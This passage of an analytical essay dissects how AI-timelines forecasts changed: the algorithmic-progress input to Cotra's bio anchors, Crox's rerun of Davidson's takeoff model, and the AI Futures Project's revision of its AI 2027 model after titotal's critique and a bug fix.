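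Data is the other complication. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models do better on benchmarks largely because developers train them on material chosen for that purpose. Qwen3, for example, was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas the older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, slightly less than in the old image study. They warn that their runs were too small to capture many of the gains, and that they did not test synthetic data.

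Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has moved in the opposite direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year once training after the main run is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He doubts that new algorithms alone could explain this rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He attributes much of the improvement to better data and to innovations that work best at large scale.

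The table shows how the attribution changes with the measured rate, keeping the 0.11 orders from physical compute fixed.

| Estimate | Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithms' share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's ninefold correction | 1.13× | None |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 43% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | 65% |
| Ho and colleagues, as Epoch AI rounds it | 3× | 77% |
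| Ho's 2026 guess | 10× | 89% |

These estimates cover different periods and stages of training, so they don't all measure the same quantity. All but the first put progress above Cotra's assumption, so it is fairly safe to say that the assumption was too low, but the figure of three quarters is much less certain.

Faster progress on benchmarks also does not refute Cotra's reason for caution, which was that researchers improve fastest at what they can measure. If much of the gain comes from data aimed at benchmarks, less of it may carry over to transformative AI.

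### The anchors and the early critics

Much early criticism of the report concerned its biological anchors. Alexander argues that the anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

That is true of the weighted average, but Alexander overstates the case by adding that the differences between horizons hardly matter next to a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, it would take 14 years to get from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of 10³¹, and 27 years to reach 10³⁸. At the measured 10.7-fold, it would take 8 and 15 years. The choice of horizon still matters, but the faster growth reduces its effect from 13 years to 7.

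Two critics noticed the weak input early. The blogger Nostalgebraist observed that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Nostalgebraist's main objection, however, was that Cotra's model restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. Alexander considers that objection mistaken, because calculating a date from the assumption is still useful.

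Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put new numbers into the model in 2022. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and his median was about 2036 instead of Cotra's 2052. That rate is 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, well below Epoch AI's figure. He also lowered the computation needed relative to the brain and gave more weight to short horizons, so faster algorithms explain only part of his earlier date. He later withdrew his one change in the other direction, which was slower progress in hardware.

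Hobbhahn's more lasting criticism was that the model used single numbers, with no uncertainty, for the rates for algorithms and hardware, two of its most important inputs. On the schedule above, without the limit on algorithms, rates between 1.3-fold and threefold give dates from 2047 to 2033. A forecaster who thought that whole range plausible would have given the early 2030s a much higher probability than Cotra's model, which gave only about 10% by 2032.

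### Why a forecast was wrong and why its author changed it

The comparison explains why a median of 2050 looks too late from 2026, but not why Cotra moved hers to 2040 in 2022. She did that mainly because she had lowered the bar for a transformative system. Epoch AI's estimate for language models did not appear until 2024, so it could not have influenced her revision, even though the input it measures can account for most of the original forecast's error.

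The comparison also does not show what Cotra would have published in 2020 with a better estimate of algorithmic progress. The calculation changes only that rate, but Cotra has said that the model's output was close to her beliefs at the time. If the model had given 2033, she might have accepted the earlier date, or she might have reconsidered the training requirement and raised it.

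## Re-running one model with new inputs: Davidson's forecast from 2040 to 2028

Comparing assumed growth with measured growth can reveal a wrong input, but finding how far a correction moves the forecast date requires rerunning the model. In 2025 John Crox reran Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with faster growth, with a lower training requirement, and with both. With the original forecast, this gives four dates, which are enough to work out how much of the revision came from each change.

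### How the model works

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures AI's ability by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means automation would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they tried. The milestone is 100% of these tasks. Crox calls this "full economic automation", but it excludes physical labour and does not require anyone to use the AI.

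Two inputs link this share to effective compute. The first is the training requirement for 100% automation, which is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The second is the effective FLOP gap, the distance between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, which puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, but he considered anything from one to eight orders plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggests about two.

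At each time step in the simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can automate. Automation speeds up research on chips and software, which in turn allows more automation. It also raises economic output, so more money goes into the next training run.

If AI automates a share x of research tasks, the immediate boost to research lies between two limits:

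1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The lower limit comes from people moving to the tasks AI hasn't automated. The upper limit applies if AI does an unlimited amount of the automated work, so that only the human tasks hold research back. Automating 20% of tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating 50% by a factor of 2 to 8. The exponent of three reflects Davidson's guess about how much unautomated tasks hold back the rest.

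Each doubling of cumulative software research yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Investment also accelerates at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors realize how much it could be worth. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the best-guess run takes five years to go from 20% to 100% automation, versus 14 years if AI does not help.

### Why the model has several published dates

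Moving from Cotra's model to Davidson's is a model change, since Davidson's, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, combines her framework with existing economic models of automation. The size of the resulting shift depends on which figures one compares:

| Cotra's framework | Davidson's model | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2053 | 2043 | Median of many simulations |
| 2050 | 2044 | Single run with best-guess inputs |
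| No equivalent | About 2039 | The same run, if AI can make up for less training by thinking longer |

In the single runs, Davidson attributed about six years to AI speeding up progress and about two to faster growth in spending. The net shift was only six years because other features of the model delay the date. The milestone is also harder than Cotra's, and Davidson assumed it needs ten times as much compute.

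Thinking longer can mean generating many answers and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions improved performance on maths problems as much as using a model 30 times larger. He estimates that this option brings full automation forward by about five years.

Crox and others start from 2040, the date given by the interactive version introduced in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. This version includes the option of longer thinking, which probably explains why its date is close to 2039 rather than 2044. The move from 2043 to 2040 is not a revision, because 2043 is the median of the simulations and 2040 is the result of a single run.

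The model leaves out the supply of training data and the delay between building an AI system and using it. In a review that Davidson encouraged, Kannegieter gave five arguments for medians later than the report's.

### What Crox changed

Crox kept the equations and the milestone, so his revision consists entirely of value changes. He raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, to match Epoch AI's measurements, and lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The interactive model has no single setting for growth, so he had to alter several:

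| Input | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of computation that goes to training, before wake-up | 0.5475 | 1.5 |
| The same, after wake-up | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in the share of capital, labour and compute that goes to chip research | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Growth in the share of labour and compute that goes to software research | About 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Training requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10³² FLOP |

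Davidson left the return to software research at 1.25. At that value, if research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, software improves 2.4¹·²⁵-fold a year, or about threefold, which is Epoch AI's figure.

The original 2.5-fold growth seems to conflict with the 3.6-fold that Scott Alexander gives for the same model. Most of the difference may come from how one combines the inputs. Compounding the original settings once a year, with no improvement in chips, gives about 2.4-fold growth. But Davidson defines his growth rates as compounding continuously, and he estimated that computation per dollar was improving by about 25% a year. Together, these assumptions give about 3.5-fold growth.

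The same ambiguity may affect the re-run. In Davidson's report, the share of computation used for training grows about threefold a year after wake-up, and the original setting of 1.1 produces that growth only if it compounds continuously. If it does, Crox's 1.5 means 4.5-fold growth a year, although he intended 2.5-fold. The re-run would then have assumed faster growth than Epoch AI measured, at least until spending reached the model's limits, and its dates would be somewhat too early.

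### Dividing the 11 years

| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

The forecast moved 11.1 years earlier, if 2040 and 2032 mean the start of the year and "late" means nine tenths of the way through. Faster growth makes the forecast 5.1 years earlier with the old requirement and 3.1 years earlier with the new one. The lower requirement makes it eight years earlier with the old growth and six years earlier with the new. The Shapley average, which is each input's mean effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed, is 4.1 years for growth and seven for the requirement. If 2040 and 2032 mean the middle of the year, growth's share rises to 4.6 years.

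Crox attributed about half of the change to growth. That is roughly right if growth is updated first, when it accounts for 46% of the revision. If growth is updated second, it accounts for 28%, and the average of the two is 37%. The split matters because Crox called the growth update uncontroversial and the requirement debatable. Someone who accepts only the growth update should expect full automation in late 2034, six years later than with both updates.

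The growth update had less effect than the basic formula at the start of this report suggests. It raised growth from 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude) to twelvefold (1.08), so the formula would cut a 15-year wait to under six years. The re-run cut it only to about ten. One reason is probably that the model caps training at 10% of the world's computation, and faster growth reaches that cap sooner. Davidson had estimated that faster software progress alone would bring the date forward by two to five years.

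Crox's result for the effect of the requirement agrees well with Davidson's own tests. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median of the simulations moved from 2043.3 to 2033.7, or 1.9 years per order of magnitude. Crox's change works out to 2.2 years per order of magnitude. The model's response to a lower requirement is therefore fairly well established, but there is weaker evidence that the requirement should be lowered.

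### From 2.5% automated to a lower requirement

Crox inferred the new requirement from what AI could already do in late 2024. He estimated the effective compute of the best models, judged what share of AI research tasks they could automate, and added the increase in effective compute needed, in Davidson's model, to get from that share to 100%.

He based the compute estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, whose size and training data are public. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5 × 10²⁶ after adjusting for algorithmic progress since 2022. He put OpenAI's o1 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, using its price to estimate its size. This estimate assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, so the two updates are not independent. At the model's original rate of about 1.3-fold a year, the adjustment and the inferred compute requirement would both be roughly eight times smaller.

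He chose 2.5% for the share, from a range of 1% to 10%, and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. His main evidence was RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. In late 2024 the best models matched human researchers who had about four hours, at a tenth of the cost, but people gained more from additional time. Such results show that AI could do some useful research work, but they don't measure that work's share of researchers' pay, which is the input the model uses.

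The final step adds about 5.4 orders of magnitude, the distance from 2.5% to 100% if the whole range from 1% to 100% spans six. Applying the same method to other starting assumptions gives these requirements:

| Share automated in 2024 | Distance from 1% to 100% | Inferred requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 orders | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 2.5% | 6 orders | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| 1% | 6 orders | 10³³ FLOP |
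| 1% | 8 orders | 10³⁵ FLOP |

The result is fairly robust to errors in the share, as Crox said. A tenfold error in the share changes the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or two to three years. The result is much more sensitive to the distance, and the observations from 2024 provide no evidence about that.

Those observations count against the original inputs. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation, AI in the model automates nothing below 10³⁰ FLOP, which is a thousand times Crox's estimate for o1. If AI could automate even 1% of research in 2024, at least one of the two inputs was wrong. Crox kept the gap and lowered the requirement. Crox could instead have kept the requirement and widened the gap to about 6.7 orders of magnitude, which is within the range Davidson thought plausible. That would also bring the date forward,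 because AI would start helping with research sooner, but Crox did not run this case.

Davidson had used the same kind of evidence differently, to reject simulations whose inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. He redrew every input except the requirement, because Cotra's distribution already reflected that nobody was close to building transformative AI. This left the requirement unchanged and shrank the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

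Crox also generalizes from research to the whole economy. In Davidson's model, AI research is easier to automate than other cognitive work. If AI could do 2.5% of research tasks in 2024, it could probably do less than 2.5% of cognitive tasks in general, which would imply a higher requirement for automating all of them.

### The shape of the automation curve

The distance between 2.5% and 100% depends on a curve that Davidson chose partly for convenience. The model sets the distance from 1% to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess was that the two distances are about equal or the first is larger. He did not use that guess because, with a low requirement, it would have implied that AI at the time could already do far more than 1% of the economy's tasks.

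Using his best guess in Crox's calculation would raise the requirement from 2 × 10³² to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP and delay the date by two or three years. It would have the opposite effect in the original model, where a critic who edited the code found that making the two distances equal brought the date forward by a little over two years. The original model fixes the requirement for 100%, so stretching the lower part of the curve makes early automation easier, whereas Crox fixes the starting point in 2024, so the same stretch raises the requirement for 100%.

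The critic's main objection was that the code ties the bottom of the curve to the top. It takes the seventh root of the gap as its unit of distance and places every level of automation a set number of units below 100%:

| Share of tasks | Units below 100% | Requirement with a gap of 4 orders | Requirement if 100% becomes 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 4 | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ |
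| 20% | 7 | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ |
| 0% | 10.5 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸·⁵ |

In the last column, a forecaster now thinks the hardest tasks need much more compute but has not changed their estimate for the easiest 20%. The model nevertheless cuts the compute needed for 5% automation by a factor of about 12, and wake-up arrives roughly two and a half years earlier. It is hard to see why raising the requirement for the hardest tasks should lower it for the easiest. Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, we should expect them to be bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it does not help a forecaster who has separate evidence about the easiest and hardest tasks.

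The choice of curve matters most when the gap is very small. If a single technique could take AI from 20% to 100%, Davidson's curve would bring the date forward by a little over a year, compared with 3.4 years on a curve with the lower levels unchanged.

The model's curve also differs from the smoother one Crox used to infer the requirement. With 2 × 10³² entered as the requirement, a 10²⁷ FLOP system automates about 6% of tasks in the model rather than 2.5%. Correcting this would raise the requirement to about 5 × 10³² and delay the date by less than a year.

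A deeper problem is that the percentage may not be measurable. Davidson conceded that precise claims about it would be very hard to evaluate, and suggested that sceptics treat it as an arbitrary scale between today's AI and full automation. Such a scale is good enough for exploring how a takeoff might unfold, but not for Crox's purpose, because nobody can say whether the AI of 2024 stood at 2.5% on it.

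### The scenarios and the first two years

Crox's headline date of around 2030 does not come from the interactive model. It is roughly the average of three scenarios that he worked out in spreadsheets, with growth rates set by hand and almost no help from AI until the final year:

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks automated in 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1% to 100% | 4.5 orders | 6 orders | 8 orders |
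| Growth | No slowdown | Modest slowdown | Severe slowdown |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | 2035 |

He did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so 2030 is not a median.

The aggressive scenario has failed. In it, AI was supposed to automate all tasks by the end of 2026, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters did not expect even a Superhuman AI Researcher until 2027. AI was also supposed to master nearly every benchmark from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025, including the first three levels of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but the best models were still failing more than half of those problems. Another of the scenario's signs, mathematics papers in which AI did most of the research, did appear in 2026.

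The central scenario has done better on the predictions that can be checked. Crox expected Anthropic to reach its third AI safety level by the end of 2025, and the company activated that level's protections in May 2025. He also expected OpenAI to release o4, but it released only a smaller version, o4-mini, before moving on to GPT-5. His most important milestones were AI being able to automate 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. Nobody can score these without an agreed way to measure the share, so two years of events have barely tested the requirement he inferred.

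Crox's cost estimates already look too low. In the central scenario, companies train the best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion. A reader suggested that this would be an underestimate, and Crox agreed, noting that GPT-4.5 had cost an estimated $400 million to train, while OpenAI had spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. He had pictured a single training run taking half of a company's compute budget. If it takes about 5%, the model's training runs may still be the right size, but they are a poor guide to what companies can afford.

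## Comparing two models: AI 2027 and its December 2025 successor

Crox did not change Davidson's equations, so four runs were enough to divide that revision between its two causes. The AI Futures Project changed both inputs and equations when it replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. With every input at its median, the forecast for the Superhuman Coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project published an estimate of how many of those five years came from each change.

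### The April 2025 model

The older model had two versions. The simpler one, which the project later used for its comparison, extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length an SC would need. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, list its inputs. These were Lifland's values:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon, at 80% reliability | 15 minutes | None (a single value) |
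| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed for SC | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |
| Speedup of algorithmic progress once SC exists | 8.5-fold | 2.5-fold to 40-fold |

The horizons are in working time, so ten years means 20,000 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings.

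The model did not assume that every doubling takes equally long. In 45% of the simulations each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, in another 45% all doublings took the same time, and in the remaining 10% each took 10% longer. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the 16.3 doublings take 37 months. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73.

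The model then shortened this wait to allow for AI's help with AI research. It counted the wait in months of progress at the 2024 pace and assumed that half of that progress came from algorithms and half from compute. AI sped up only the algorithmic half, by a factor that rose from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when SC arrived. Here is the whole calculation with Lifland's medians:

| Step | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant doubling time |
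|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings | 37 months | 73 months |
| Add time for speed and cost | 41 months | 77 months |
| Apply the research speedup | 21 months | 40 months |
| Subtract the companies' internal lead | 20 months | 39 months |
| Date, counting from April 2025 | December 2026 | July 2028 |

Both dates are within two months of the AI Futures Project's dates for the two cases, January 2027 and September 2028. Lifland's full simulation, with all the uncertainty and all three growth patterns, gave a median of August 2027.

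Jurkovic thought an SC would need a horizon of only six weeks of work, one eightieth of Lifland's figure, yet his median was also in 2027. This disagreement matters less if growth accelerates. At the 2024 pace, the last eightyfold increase in the horizon takes 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if each doubling is 10% faster than the last, because the later doublings are short.

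The other version started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then added time for each ability the tasks do not test, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. With Lifland's settings, its median was December 2028. He gave this version significantly more weight because it estimated the gaps between benchmarks and real work explicitly instead of allowing for them with a longer required horizon. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same version and got 2032.

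### titotal's critique and the corrections

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied first in a forum comment and then, in December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

Much of the critique concerned the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. That period is T ÷ (1 − d), where T is the first doubling time and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. With Lifland's medians, it is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029 whatever its starting length, even without any research speedup. Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays SC by only eight months at the 2024 pace. With a constant doubling time, the same cut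 would delay it by more than 13 years.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Under that rule, the 15-nanosecond start would delay SC by about 159 years. This answers the objection that the curve ignores AI's present ability, but it also makes the result depend on the current doubling time, estimates of which ranged from 2.5 to seven months.

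titotal also extended the model backwards in time and found that the research speedup fell below 1 in earlier years, as if the AI of the time had slowed researchers down. This exposed the bug in the formula for the speedup. The code took a geometric average of the starting and final speedups, when Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1. Halfway to SC, the code gave a speedup of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing it moved the median of the simulations nine months later.

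Other criticisms led to smaller concessions. A widely shared graph of the project's predicted time horizons did not come from the model, and its curve had a separate bug. The RE-Bench part of the other version added little, and the project dropped it from the new model. The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

titotal's broader conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that decisions such as whether to start law school depend on a view about timelines anyway, and that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't show that the output deserved much weight. In their first reply they had said that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later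 added a note that it might.

Some corrections predate the critique. In May 2025, largely in response to Johnson, Lifland had revised both versions of the model and published the effect of each change on the median, in months:

| Change | Time-horizon version | RE-Bench version |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Accelerating growth becomes more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
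| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Higher starting share for software | −1 | −3 |
| New projection for research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New projection for compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about the rate of acceleration | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of the effects | +21 | +13 |
| Actual change in the median | +18 | +15 |

Lifland attributed the mismatch to noise, since each figure came from 5,000 simulations and could be off by a month or two. But if he had made the changes one after another, keeping the earlier ones in place, their effects would have added up to the right total apart from rounding. He therefore probably tested each change separately, and some of the mismatch may come from interactions between the changes.

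The May revision moved the median of the time-horizon version to February 2029, and fixing the bug as well moved it to November 2029. The fix seems to add nine months whether it is applied before or after the May changes. Together the corrections moved the median 27 months later and lowered the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They closed almost half the gap between the old model's original median and its successor's before the successor existed.

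### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model still extends METR's trend, but it ties the horizon to effective compute instead of to months of progress. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. Lifland's median for d rose from 0.9 to 0.92.

The April model had drawn a smooth curve between today's research speedup and the one expected at SC. Its successor calculates the speedup at each moment from these steps:

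1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the level of the Automated Coder (AC).
2. People and AI divide the coding between them. Tasks can replace one another only slightly, so the ones AI cannot do yet hold back the rest.
3. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
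4. Experiments improve software efficiency, with allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The skill with which researchers choose experiments, which the project calls research taste, also counts.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

For the third step the model uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution. In simplified form:

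experiments = [a × Cᵖ + (1 − a) × Lᵖ]^(1/p)

C is compute for experiments and L is coding labour, each relative to today's level, and a is the weight on compute. The median for p is −0.15, which makes compute and labour slight complements. If both have equal weight, a tenfold increase in coding labour alone gives 2.9 times as many experiments, compared with ten times as many if compute also increases tenfold.

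The simulation starts in 2012, so the forecasters could compare its early years with the historical record, which they had not done with the April model. However, the extra detail requires 33 parameters, and the project acknowledges that only some of them rest on data.

### The five-year breakdown

The AI Futures Project divided the delay in SC's arrival as follows, using Lifland's median parameters:

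| Change | Years later | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 | Value |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before SC | About 2 | Model, including the bug fix |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | About 1 | Value |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input to research | About 1 | Model |

About two of the five years come from changed values and three from changed equations. The largest part of the shift combines the correction for diminishing returns with a lower estimate of how much AI helps before the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, which includes the bug fix.

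The announcement gives rounded figures and does not include the order in which the project made the changes. The order must matter somewhat, because a given delay in the underlying trend moves the date by fewer calendar months when AI is speeding up research. Between April and December, Lifland raised the median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and raised d to 0.92. If the required horizon stays the same, the 16.3 doublings then take 53 months instead of 37. This moves the date about nine months later with the April model's research speedup, or 16 months later with no speedup. The project's figure for all the parameter estimates, about a year, lies between the two.

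The two years attributed to weaker research automation also look too large for a change made to the April model on its own. In the calculation above, the speedup shortens the wait by about 1.6 years when growth accelerates. Removing it entirely would add only that much, and the new model just reduces it. The project probably measured this change after others had already lengthened the wait, which gave the speedup more time to act. Adding two years to January 2027 would therefore probably overstate the effect of correcting research automation alone.

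Lifland's May figures are a partial check on the December breakdown. Diminishing returns had moved the simulated median by 13 months, and the bug fix moved it by nine. The total of 22 months is close to the breakdown's two years, although the May medians came from a mixture of growth patterns. Weaker research automation seems to have been the largest part of the revision, but the number of years it accounts for depends on the method.

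### New evidence or better modelling

The breakdown of the change in the model's output supports the project's statement that better modelling mattered more than new evidence. Changed equations account for about three years and changed values for about two. The announcement ties 0.6 of those two years to new observations, which showed time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than the April medians implied. It does not link the other 1.4 years to particular observations. Even if new evidence prompted all the changed values, modelling would still account for more.

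The 0.6 years may overstate the evidence for a later date, because the comparison used only horizons at 80% reliability. It did not include the strong result at 50% reliability from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025.

New data was not the main reason for the longer doubling time either. GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% reliability when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. This implies a doubling time of seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 15-minute horizon was the forecasting model's starting point, or 5.3 months if measured from 1 April, when the simulations began. (*Response to titotal’s critique* gives about four months because it counts 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2.) Lifland noted that this evidence was not his primary reason for the change.

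For a reader who never trusted the April model, the relevant parts of the revision are the 0.6 years and any evidence for the slower growth of compute and staff.

### Why the gap can also be 3.25 years

The project gives the difference between the models as 3.25 to 5 years. The April model put SC in September 2028 if the doubling time was constant, which gives the lower figure, and in January 2027 if the trend accelerated, which gives the higher one. The project used the accelerating case to break down the difference because the new model's median parameters also assume acceleration.

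The choice of starting point determines whether the breakdown counts the switch to accelerating growth. If the comparison starts from September 2028, the switch is included and brings the date forward by 20 months. The other changes then add about five years, for a net delay of 3.25 years. Neither starting point fully describes the April model, which gave the two growth patterns equal probability. Comparing the simulated medians avoids the choice, and by that measure the new model's date for SC was also about five years later.

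### How much the forecasters' own dates moved

Lifland's own median for SC in April was 2030, well after the median from either version of his model. He had added time to account for unknown errors, and in December he wrote that he was glad he had.

Lifland did not publish a new median for SC in December, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The simulated median for SC was about five years after August 2027, or roughly August 2032. The simulated median for AC was late 2030. If Lifland expected the same gap between the two milestones as in the simulation, his mid-2032 median for AC implies a median for SC around spring 2034, a little under four years later than his April forecast. His median for top-expert-dominating AI moved by a similar amount, 3.5 years.

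The headline figure of five years overstates how much Lifland changed his mind, mostly because the published comparison starts from the version of the model he trusted less. Measured from December 2028, the median of his preferred version, the model's output moved by a little under four years, as his own beliefs did.

It explains Kokotajlo's change less well. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, he described his own shift as "more like from 2027 to 2029", because he and Lifland prefer different settings. But modelling seems to have influenced him strongly. He still felt intuitively that the AC was no more than five years away, and expected events to roughly follow *AI 2027*, a year or two later. He moved to a later date mainly because he trusted the model more than his intuition. He adopted its median but widened the range on both sides.

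### The shape of the trend

The project corrected the April model's treatment of research but kept the assumption titotal had criticized most heavily. Lifland and Kokotajlo decided, for two main reasons, that the 45% weight on accelerating growth had been too low.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A constant doubling time never produces an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible at some finite level of effective compute, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long they take people. If horizon length instead measured intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, there might always be a task too hard for the AI. The argument also doesn't establish when growth must speed up, and this could happen after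 the AC arrives. Lifland's best guess is that growth will speed up gradually and that the change will become noticeable before the AC arrives.

The other argument is that later doublings should need less additional compute because they require different skills. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

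Lifland tested the curve against his own experience by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, before he knew what d his estimates implied. His estimates for the jumps from one hour to four hours and from one week to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Those for the jumps from one week to four weeks and from one year to four years implied 0.7. His estimates therefore suggest that growth should accelerate slowly at first and sharply later, whereas the model uses one value of d throughout. He tried other curves but found none that was as simple and fitted better. He also agreed with titotal that the faster growth of horizons since 2024 was not strong evidence for acceleration, so the assumption of acceleration rests mostly on the conceptual arguments.

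The forecast depends heavily on it:

| Model and milestone | Accelerating growth | Constant doublings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 model, Lifland's medians, SC | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's settings, AC | 2029 | 2034 |
| December 2025 model, a reader's run on the website, AC | Not given | 2042 |

In the new model, "constant" means that each doubling takes the same amount of effective compute. The reader who got 2042 had set d to 1 on the model's website, where Lifland's settings were originally the default. If the reader kept his other settings, switching to constant doublings delayed the predicted AC by about a decade.

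The assumed shape of the trend is questionable, and it probably matters more in the new model because research automation matters less. In the April calculation, constant doubling times added 36 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the strong research speedup reduced to 19 calendar months. The December model corrects that questionable speedup to a weaker one and assumes that compute growth will slow, so a milestone that needs more effective compute is delayed much more.

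The 2034 date may exaggerate the effect, since Kokotajlo doubted that the required horizon should stay fixed when the trend changes. He also got 2030 by assuming that the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it had recently. He doubted that this pace would last, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep expanding it as fast once it made up most of their training compute.

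METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports an even wider range. Its author, Thomas Kwa, found that changing d could by itself move the AC from 2028 to 2049. That is a span of 21 years, four times the whole December revision. Kwa concluded that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter and built an alternative with eight parameters that does not use them. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

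f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × ln(E ÷ E₅₀)))

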